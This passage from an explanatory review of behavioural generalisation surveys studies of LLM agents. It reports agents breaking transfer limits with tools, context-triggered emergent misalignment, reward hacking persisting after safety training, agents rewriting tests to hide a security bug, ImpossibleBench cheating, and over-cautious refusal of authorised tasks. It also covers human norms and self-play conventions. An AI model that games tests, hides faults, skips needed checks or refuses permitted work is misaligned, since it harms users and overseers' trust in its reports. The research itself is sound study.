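An agent can also bring about the new conditions itself. In one of their simulations, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. With nine of the ten trees left, the chance of a new one at each step was about 29%. With none left, it was one in a million. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. It had not experienced scarcity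 before because it had never chopped well enough to cause it.

Varied training also requires a correct reward in every situation the designers add. An engineer who can't find subtle bugs can't correctly label code that contains them, no matter how many examples there are. So variety can separate two goals when designers have thought of how the goals differ and can judge the cases that reveal the difference. The experiments mostly tested such cases. We don't know how often other training leaves a harmful ambiguity, since most published examples were designed to show one.

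Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep track of several goals that fit its training and ask a person when those goals conflict. The flight assistant would then ask Alice whether she wanted the cheap daytime flight. But many goals fit any limited training, so an agent that asked whenever any of them conflicted might ask about almost everything.

### Rewards based on a person's intent

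People often settle this kind of ambiguity by guessing what someone is trying to do. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to make that guess for a robot. For example, a person might show the robot how to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot could learn to avoid laptops, even though the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything that water can damage.

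The method has three steps:

1. The robot learns a reward function from the demonstrations in the usual way.
2. A language model compares the demonstrations with movements the person didn't choose, such as the shortest path, and describes the intent behind the difference.
3. In a new scene, the language model decides which objects matter for that intent. The robot treats each of these as the training object with the same role, and treats the rest as distractions.

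If f is this replacement of new objects by old ones, the reward for a new movement ξ′ is

new reward(ξ′) = learned reward(f(ξ′)).

The learned reward never changes. Suppose the person packed a paintbrush and the inferred intent was "pack art supplies". The robot then treats modelling clay as a paintbrush and packs it too. Matching by appearance might have picked a dish scrubber instead, and matching by name a toothbrush. Amin and colleagues report that their method did better than both kinds of matching on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, and also worked on a real robot arm.

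The demonstrations are still ambiguous, and the method resolves the ambiguity with the language model's general knowledge of what people usually want. "Pack painting supplies" fits the paintbrush as well as "pack art supplies", but under that intent the robot should leave the clay behind. People with unusual preferences or reasons are more likely to get the wrong result. The method also doesn't address a change like the swapped buttons, because f replaces objects but doesn't change the effects of the robot's actions.

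## How language models' trained conduct changes with the setting

Large language models learn much of their good conduct in conversation. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it further on answers to users, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. In a conversation the model can only write, so it turns down a dangerous request by writing a refusal, and it can cause harm only through the person who reads its answer.

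A language model can run as an agent, inside a program that acts on what the model writes. The program lists the available tools, such as one that sends email or moves money. When the model writes a request in the right format (a tool call), the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished. Some agents also keep notes, which the program loads into later sessions. The weights may be the same as in the chat window, but the actions, the observations and the length of the task are different.

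Training a model in conversation can leave open how it should behave when it can also take actions. A model that can only write earns the same rewards whether it learns "don't write harmful things" or "don't cause harm". Goal misgeneralization arises from this kind of ambiguity. Developers also train models on programming and tool use, so taking actions is not always entirely new to them.

### The same request with and without tools

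*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) kept the prompts and rules fixed and varied only whether the model could act. The rules of a simulated bank forbade transferring more than $1,000 at once or splitting a larger sum into several transfers. In one version of the experiment, the model could only write. In a second, it could make transfers. In a third, it could attempt transfers, but the bank blocked the forbidden ones.

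The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model broke the rules, either by recommending something forbidden (without tools) or by making or attempting a forbidden transfer (with tools).

| Request | Llama 3.1 70B, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
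| Needs arithmetic first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claims administrative authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Presented as an emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Llama broke the rules only when it had tools. In one example from the study, an unnamed model was asked to move $2,000. It refused in the text version, citing the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had tools. In their summary, Yu and colleagues describe both models as perfectly compliant in text, but Mistral was not. In emergencies, Mistral did no worse with tools than without them.

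Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the arithmetic cases and completed one in 41%, and they conclude that blocking hid about half of the violations. The 41% figure may only reflect how they counted, because both percentages cover all 100 runs, and the design implies that the bank blocked transfers in 50 of them. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 of the blocked runs and 41 of the unblocked runs, it would have attempted one in 82 runs and completed one in 41 while behaving the same way in both conditions.

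The experiment covers only one task, transferring funds, and two fairly old open-weight models, and the researchers wrote the prompts to stress-test the rules. The results are good evidence that access to tools can change a model's conduct, but the percentages are a poor guide to other tasks or newer models.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal in chat did not reliably predict whether it would refuse the same request when it could call tools. In the worst cases, models made tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for a plainer mismatch, in which a model refuses in its text but makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

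One possible explanation is that the signal that produces refusals in chat is weaker when the model chooses an action. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that the signal was weaker in four of the five models. But restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, and when it did prevent one, the model usually made no call rather than a safe one. The weaker signal therefore seems to be only part of the problem.

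*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong thing to train in an agent. A text is harmful because of what it contains, but whether a bank transfer is theft depends on what the user authorised, and the text the model sees may not include this. The paper recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing those permissions outside the model. That would have stopped Llama's larger transfers, but missing information doesn't explain why Llama attempted them, since the prompt stated the limit. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) keep refusal training but teach the agent, at each step, to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse.

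Newer models can also be too cautious when a task looks risky. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and Huang (2026) separately varied how risky a task looked and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Models also differ widely. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in 35 scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misconduct. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost none. Rates were near zero when a scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity.

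### Misalignment that depends on context

Training can also make a model behave badly only in some settings. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

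Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether the usual remedies remove the problem or only confine it to such prompts. One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones, so they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

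The setting had a larger effect when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The figure was 25% when it was told to format its answers as Python code, although the questions were still about things like making money quickly.

These results make sense if, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest, training can lower a model's errors in two ways. The model can learn to misbehave in general, or only in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Training on good examples from ordinary conversation discourages general misconduct, but not misconduct that occurs only near code. Testers who don't know what the bad examples looked like are unlikely to find a prompt that triggers it.

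Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions in the Python format. This was still ten times the rate without that format, and two of the eight questions accounted for much of the misalignment.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Researchers hope the model will then behave badly only when told to. The bad behaviour mostly disappeared from ordinary tests, but other instructions brought it back, including one to be direct and honest. In another experiment, telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the character the researchers had tried to suppress.

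After the remedy, fewer misaligned answers remained when the training resembled what developers do in practice. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction led it to give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. All these experiments used small amounts of extra training, so the rates don't indicate how often commercial models have such triggers.

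Dubiński and colleagues also describe a study in a more realistic setting that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The models in that study had learned to reward hack, or get high scores without doing the task properly, and had become misaligned more broadly. MacDiarmid's team then gave them ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with agentic tasks.

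This study is the most direct evidence that good conduct learned in chat may not carry over when a model acts as an agent, because the researchers measured the same models in both settings before and after the training. The result resembles renewal, in which a rat that has lost its fear in one box shows it again in another. However, the 70% figure is the highest from any of the tests. The models had also learned to cheat before the safety training began, so the study doesn't show that every model that behaves well in chat behaves worse in other settings. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90% in the same study, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

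### Notes carried from one task to another

An agent with memory can carry something it learned in one session into a very different one without any change to its weights. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how this goes wrong when nobody intends harm. Agents did 20 low-stakes programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

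In a new session, the program loaded the note and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes, such as changing the account for a $1.2 million payment run. The user had asked for the action, but the records contained a reason to check with the user first. In other tasks, the agent could have found the problem by running a check itself. A model that rated the stakes from 1 to 10 gave the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

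Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. Notes from programming chores increased these failures about as much in everyday tasks as in programming tasks.

One cause is that the notes leave out the conditions. Suppose the user lets the agent act without asking only when it cleans up old files. The agent could write "when deleting old files, act without asking" or just "act without asking". An agent that follows the first note exactly does no harm in other tasks, but one that follows the second stops asking in every task. Acting without asking is still right for the clean-up, just as the robot's cached value of 9 was right before the motor wore out. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how much 599 notes permitted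 on a five-level scale. By its ratings, 93% permitted more than the user had.

But careful notes would not be enough. Agents that got the full transcript of the chore instead of a note still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of runs. A transcript leaves nothing out, so the agents must have drawn a broader rule from it themselves. When the task was to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts did about as much damage as notes in several models.

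Two other results weaken the objection that "you don't need to keep asking me" sounds like a standing preference, and that an assistant that stops asking is therefore only doing as it was told. First, the notes also led agents to skip checks that they could have run without disturbing anyone. Second, when the user said only "you should prioritize speed here", which refers to the present task, just 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. The notes about speed also led to unsafe actions, though usually less often.

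Procedures spread in the same way. In another experiment, agents updated out-of-date tests for code that was correct, and often wrote in their notes that a failing test should be changed. They then encountered correct tests that had caught real faults. One of these faults gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role. Agents with notes hid it in 33 of 60 runs, usually by rewriting the test to expect the wrong result, while agents without memory did so in none of 15 runs.

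Notes from such repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed, going from 18% to 19%. Newer Sonnet and Opus models were affected more than older ones, so general improvement doesn't reliably solve the problem, but Fable 5's result shows that a capable model can avoid it on this benchmark. Fable 5 was less resistant to notes about feedback. When given notes from users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

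The study tested mostly Claude models, in simulations designed to reveal this kind of failure. The program also loaded every note automatically, whereas a memory system that retrieved only notes about similar tasks might do less harm. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents make these mistakes in real work, but the comparison between runs with and without memory is strong evidence that harmless sessions can cause them.

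### Why safe conduct may be harder to generalize

Agents can often do a new task competently but not safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly because the best way to do a task safely may depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than the best way to do it without regard to safety.

When a drone flies straight to a target, moving the target 10 cm to the left moves no point on the path by more than 10 cm. But if there is a forbidden zone between the drone and the target, the same change may make it shorter to go round the left side of the zone than the right, and much of the path then shifts by several metres. A learner that has practised on a few targets can therefore guess the straight path to a new target more easily than the safe path.

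The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. If Q describes the task and K(Q) is the best rule for choosing actions in it, the constant is the largest possible value of

‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

which is the change in the rule divided by the change in the task. A higher constant usually makes a relationship harder to learn from examples.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a result for systems whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and a disturbance. The ordinary rule does best on average and the safe one does best against the worst disturbance. In the simplest case, with a single number as the state, a weight of a on that state, a weight of 1 on the action and a standard cost for acting, their theorem gives

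constant of the safe rule ≥ (constant of the ordinary rule) / 6a.

For a = 0.05, the safe rule is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. For a = 0.2, the theorem guarantees a factor of only 0.83, so it doesn't show that the safe rule is more sensitive. The guarantee is strong only when a is close to zero, where little of the system's state carries over from one step to the next and the ordinary rule needs to do little in any task. In simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe rule, even where the theorem didn't guarantee it.

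The researchers also trained agents to imitate either a teacher that considered safety or one that ignored it. The table shows how much the agents' actions differed from their teacher's. The errors in the two settings are on different scales.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Simulated drone | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
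| Simulated drone | Withstands disturbing forces | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model handling customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model handling customer records | Follows safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model learned to imitate the safe teacher and the teacher that ignored safety about equally well on the practised tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the other. These errors measure differences from the teacher, which need not be harmful. The model was small, with a billion parameters, and it learned only by imitation. The experiments make the argument plausible for agents in general, but they can't show how much of the failure in larger models comes from the nature of safety and how much from the way developers train them.

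### Training and context that made agents safer

Safety training in an agent's own setting can last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, one user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before safety training, the model made up a dose and entered it in the patient's records, but after the training it asked the user.

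All 19 of the open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety at first, which fits the idea that safety learned in chat carries over badly. He then trained four models on safety and afterwards on helpfulness. To measure how much of the first training survived, he calculated

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

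If a model scored 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, it would have kept (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%, of the difference between the first two scores. The average in the experiment was also 84%, with individual models ranging from 64% to 105%. When helpfulness training came first, the safety training that followed erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

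Earlier studies, mostly of chat models refusing harmful requests, found that later training easily erased safe conduct. Plaut found that safe conduct can survive more training, but he doesn't think this contradicts the earlier studies, because his setting is so different. His result comes from one benchmark and one training method, and he hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was simply weak. Both training stages also used the same kind of simulated task, so the study doesn't show that safe conduct survives a change of setting. Across all the training schemes, models that became safer also became less helpful, even though the training data contained examples of agents that were both safe and helpful.

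The tasks an agent has just done can also affect how safely it acts. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 400 harmful requests, given either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Twenty tasks raised the share of requests handled safely by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B handled 6% safely with no prior tasks, 39% after one and 58% after twenty. The safest model, a version of Gemma 4, rose from 83% to 92%. On two other safety benchmarks, the average gains were 23 and 8 points.

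Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks gradually put the model into the role of a careful agent. The requests seem to matter more than the model's own replies, since safety also rose when the researchers replaced the replies with random text or a short agreement. But those replacements made several models much worse at using tools, and a model that stops calling tools can't do much harm with them. With their real replies, the models stayed about as good at ordinary tasks, so a loss of ability alone doesn't explain the rise in safety in that case.

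This result may be compatible with the memory study, where harmless tasks made agents less safe, because the studies used different histories and dangers. Sun's histories contained no request to be less careful, and the users then asked for something plainly harmful. Liang's users had waived confirmation or asked for speed, and then asked for something legitimate with a hidden problem. An agent could get better at recognising a harmful request while becoming less likely to check a legitimate one for problems. No experiment has yet combined the two kinds of history, for example by giving an agent 20 ordinary tasks and a note not to ask for confirmation.

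### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had acted on real computer systems. An agent that mistakes a real network for a simulated one may attack it because attacking is the right thing to do in the exercise. The agent would be wrong about its setting, as Churchill was when he looked the wrong way for traffic on Fifth Avenue, but its values would not be at fault.

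None of the experiments above tests that explanation. They show that a model's conduct depends on its setting, which the explanation assumes, but they don't show what setting an agent believed it was in. Supporting the explanation would require evidence that the agents believed the systems were simulated and would have stopped if they had known the systems were real. Agents can also do harm when they have the relevant facts or could easily get them, as when Llama broke a limit stated in its prompt or Claude skipped a check that would have revealed the problem. The misconfiguration gave the agents access to real systems, but it doesn't explain why they acted on them.

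## When the social setting changes

Churchill looked the wrong way on Fifth Avenue out of a habit that worked in London, where drivers keep to the left. People and artificial agents learn many rules that work only when others behave in a certain way. When they join a different group, they can understand the new place well and still act badly because the others follow different rules.

### Conventions and norms

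Suppose you and another person walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. You pass smoothly if you both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise you bump into each other. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other person's.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a share p of the people you meet keep right, keeping right is worth p on average and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so keeping right is better whenever p is above one half. Someone who grew up where everyone keeps left has learned that left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. Those values were correct at home but are the wrong way round where everyone keeps right. Keeping to one side is a convention, a rule that suits each person as long as most others follow it.

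A convention can last even when another would be better for everyone. Suppose two people who meet in a corridor get 2 each if both keep left, perhaps because of where the doors are, 1 each if both keep right, and 0 if they collide. If a share q of people keep left, keeping left is worth 2q on average and keeping right is worth 1 − q, so left is better only when q is above one third. Where everyone else keeps right, a single newcomer who keeps left will bump into everybody, but a group of newcomers large enough to bring q above one third could change the convention.

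A norm is a rule, such as sharing fairly, that people feel they ought to follow and may punish others for breaking. Whether following a norm leaves a person better or worse off depends on how others respond.

### Cooperation carried into a new game

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people who get used to cooperating keep cooperating when it no longer benefits them. Participants first played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each got 4 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the cooperator got nothing and the defector got 5 points in one version of the game and 6 in the other.

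The versions also differed in how long partners stayed together. After each round, the same two people played again with probability δ, which was 7/8 in the first version and 1/8 in the second. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), or 7 in the first version and 1/7 in the second. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. Defecting costs you 4 − 1 = 3 points in every later round:

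- In the first version, you gain 1 point now and lose 3 × 7 = 21 later.
- In the second version, you gain 2 points now and lose 3 × 1/7 ≈ 0.4 later.

Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile in the first version but not in the second. As expected, most people in the first group learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect.

All 96 participants then played games with strangers they wouldn't meet again. In the dictator game, one person divides 100 units of money with another, who has no say. People from the cooperative version gave away 22.7% on average, and people from the other version gave 9.5%. The researchers had adjusted the starting payments so that the cooperative group wasn't richer by this point.

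Both groups' expectations had also changed. In a game where people could entrust 50 units to a partner, those from the cooperative version expected to get 48 back and the others expected 33. But the recipient in a dictator game can't respond, so different predictions of the recipient's behaviour can't explain the difference in giving. The dictators might still have wanted to give more to people they thought were generous. To make this less likely, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and recipients who hadn't played the first game. Dictators gave 27.4% after the cooperative version and 16.5% after the other. So the practice seems to have changed how people valued giving as well as what they expected of others.

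There was no group without practice, so the results don't show whether one version made people more generous or the other made them meaner. The laboratory experiment also had only six sessions, and everyone in a session played the same version. The effect may not last long. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies in which the rules changed partway through so that cooperation stopped paying. People cooperated more just after the change than they did later, but the extra cooperation faded quickly. But even a brief effect could matter in a game like the corridor, where early choices can determine which convention a group settles on.

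The experiment grew out of the social heuristics hypothesis, the idea that people turn behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life into an automatic response, which they then use in unusual situations unless they stop to think. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The earlier game clearly affected the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but had no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.028), although people who do well on such puzzles may also differ in other ways.

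In more direct tests, researchers make people decide quickly or distract them while they decide. Several of these studies found that this made people more generous, but studies by Tinghög, Hauge and Verkoeijen and their colleagues in 2013 and 2014 found no effect. The hypothesis is consistent with some null results, because it predicts that someone who lives where people rarely benefit from cooperating will be selfish with or without time to think. But that also makes it harder to refute, unless researchers measure what participants are used to before the experiment.

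Other kinds of practice have had different effects. Peysakhovich and Rand report that Bohnet and Huck found that people who had played a trust game repeatedly with one partner were no more trusting in a later one-off game than people who had played with strangers. Herz and Taubinsky found that experience of highly competitive markets made people care less about fairness for a long time. An arrangement that produces cooperation doesn't necessarily make people more cooperative elsewhere.

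### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

Real societies differ in how much their members depend on cooperation. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues) compared how people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum worth a day or two's wages, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If both cared only about money and knew this about each other, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the other would accept.

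No society behaved like this. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia, whereas university students in industrial countries typically offer about 44%. By contrast, people tended to value options relative to one another in all 11 countries where Anlló's team tested this.

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
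|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (large camp) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

The best offer depends on what the other players will accept. At the rates in the table, a proposer who offers 20% keeps 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the money on average among the Machiguenga, but only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% in the large Hadza camp. Offering half would earn 50% in either place if nobody rejected it. A Machiguenga proposer who moved to the Hadza camp and made the same 20% offer would therefore do badly. These figures are very rough because they are based on ten low offers among the Machiguenga and five in the Hadza camp.

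Fear of rejection doesn't explain most of the generosity, though. The Tsimané and the Aché rejected no offers, yet their most common offer was half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to share out, and may have treated the money the same way. The Orma of Kenya gave generously in another of the games, which they nicknamed *harambee*, their word for collecting contributions to a school or a road. The Au sometimes rejected offers of more than half. In their society, people often refuse large gifts because accepting one creates an obligation that the giver can call in later.

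Two features of a society's economy, how much people gain from working together and how much they trade in markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers. Age, sex and wealth didn't predict what individuals offered. But the researchers themselves ranked the societies on these two features, and with so few societies the 68% figure is imprecise. Societies that trade more also differ in many other ways. Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment helps with this last problem because it assigned people to their environments at random, though it can't reproduce the effects of living in a society for a lifetime.

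### Diplomats' parking tickets

Studying people who move abroad tests more directly whether they keep the norms of their home country. Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could ignore parking tickets without legal consequences, and between November 1997 and the end of 2002 they left more than 150,000 unpaid. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries with a survey-based index of corruption in each country, on which a higher score means more corruption.

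| Country | Corruption index | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Turkey | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0 | 0 |

After adjusting for the size of each country's mission, Fisman and Miguel estimate that a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's is associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. The link also holds for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, so parking near work doesn't fully explain it. Still, the corruption index predicts an individual country's record poorly, with a simple correlation of only 0.18. Kuwait had by far the most tickets despite a fairly low corruption score. Turkey's count of zero unpaid tickets is also misleading, because its diplomats often parked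 illegally but paid their fines.

In October 2002 the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets then fell by more than 98%. Nearly all the diplomats could follow the local rule once the city could penalize them for breaking it, whatever norms they had brought with them.

Before enforcement, diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed. Fisman and Miguel put the increase at 8.4% for each extra month, but their regression uses the logarithm of the number of months, which would mean that tickets rise by only about 6% when the length of stay doubles. The proportional increase was larger for diplomats from less corrupt countries, who started with far fewer tickets. This is what we would expect if they gradually learned that nobody would punish them. But this difference between countries was no longer significant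 when the researchers tracked individual diplomats over time.

The diplomats may also have avoided tickets because they feared trouble at home, rather than because of their own norms. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, mostly about the general problem rather than diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who got tickets early in their posting also did not leave New York sooner. These findings make punishment at home a less likely explanation, but a diplomat might still avoid tickets because a superior would disapprove.

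### When tradition beats learning afresh

When a place changes, customs that suited earlier generations may no longer work. People who stay there then face a similar problem to people who move, who can at least copy their new neighbours. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) use a simple model to work out when people should still follow tradition.

In each generation, one of two actions is right and earns β, while the other loses β. With probability Δ, the environment is drawn afresh between generations, and each action is then equally likely to be right. Learners pay a cost κ to find out which action is right, so they earn β − κ. Traditionalists pay nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. If a share x of the population are traditionalists, their average payoff is

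β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / [1 − x(1 − Δ)].

This payoff falls as x rises, because traditionalists increasingly copy one another and fewer of them copy someone who has checked the environment recently. Whichever type earns more has more children, so the shares settle where both types earn the same:

x = (κ − Δβ) / [κ(1 − Δ)],

or at zero if Δ is above κ/β. Let β be 10 and κ be 4. If the environment is redrawn in one generation out of ten, 83% of people end up as traditionalists. If it is redrawn in three out of ten, 36% do, and at four out of ten there are none.

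The same shares determine how quickly a society gives up a custom that has stopped working. Suppose everyone used the old action when the environment changed. The learners switch at once, so in each generation only the traditionalists who happen to copy the old action still use it. After n generations, their share of the society is xⁿ. After three generations, that is 58% of the first society and about 5% of the second.

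In this model, traditionalists save the cost of learning, but a society with many of them is no better off on average. Everyone ends up earning β − κ = 6, the same as if everybody learned. The model probably undervalues tradition, because it assumes that learners always find the right answer. People in Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which prevents a vitamin deficiency called pellagra. They did this long before anyone knew why, and a cook who judged the ash by its obvious effects might well have left it out.

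The payoffs here depend on the environment, not on how many others take the same action. For a pure convention, such as which side to walk on, copying the people who live in the same place now is a good strategy even if the climate has changed completely.

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn estimated how much the climate varied across 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. They compared this with how highly people in 75 countries rated the importance of tradition to them, on a scale from 1 to 6. Where the ancestral climate had varied by one standard deviation more, the average rating was about 0.2 points lower. They also compared children of immigrants living in the same American cities. Those whose ancestors came from less stable climates were less likely to marry within their group or speak its language at home. Because these children live in similar surroundings, their current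 surroundings can't easily explain the difference.

These comparisons within the United States are now in dispute. In a replication also titled *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found that the code often differed from what the article described. When they made the code match the text, the effects were almost always smaller and not statistically significant. In a July 2024 revision, they call the corrected relationship "more nuanced".

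Giuliano and Nunn reject most of this in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024). They argue that the replication wrongly leaves out everyone in rural areas, and that their original conclusions hold even with the suggested changes. They concede that some estimates for Native Americans weaken considerably without rural residents, whose exclusion in one case cut the sample from 35,403 people to 9,569. The model's logic doesn't depend on who is right, but the evidence that ancient climates still affect people's attachment to tradition is less secure than it looked in 2021.

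### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Artificial agents can develop conventions without copying existing ones. In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. This works well for many competitive games, but in a cooperative game the two copies can settle on a convention that no one else knows.

Suppose two agents must each choose one of six doors without communicating. Five doors are plain and the sixth is red. The agents get 10 points each if they choose the same plain door, 8 each if they both choose the red door, and nothing if they choose different doors. Copies that train together can learn to choose the third door and score 10 every time, while another pair, trained separately, may settle on the fifth. When two agents from separate training runs meet, and each is equally likely to have learned any of the plain doors, they match one time in five and score an average of 2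 points each, compared with 8 if both had chosen the red door.

Self-play can't discover this, because a copy always shares the agent's convention. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, called other-play. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, π), while other-play looks for the highest

average over φ of J(π, φ(π)),

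where φ is a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable in the game. In the example, the partner is a copy that has had the numbers of the five plain doors shuffled. A policy of choosing the third door now scores only 2 in training, while the red door scores 8 under every shuffle, so the agent learns to choose the red door.

Hu and colleagues studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Copies of an agent that train together can develop a code in which a hint about one colour means "play your oldest card". A new partner would take the hint literally or use a different code. Shuffling the colours during training makes a code useless unless it works for any assignment of colours.

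Relabelling helps only with choices that the designers have correctly identified as interchangeable. An agent also can't learn from it which choice people tend to make. If most people would choose the plain door nearest the entrance, the agent can learn this only from data on people or by watching its partner, because the game's rewards fit every convention equally well. The delivery robot's rewards similarly fitted both "Anna" and "room 12".

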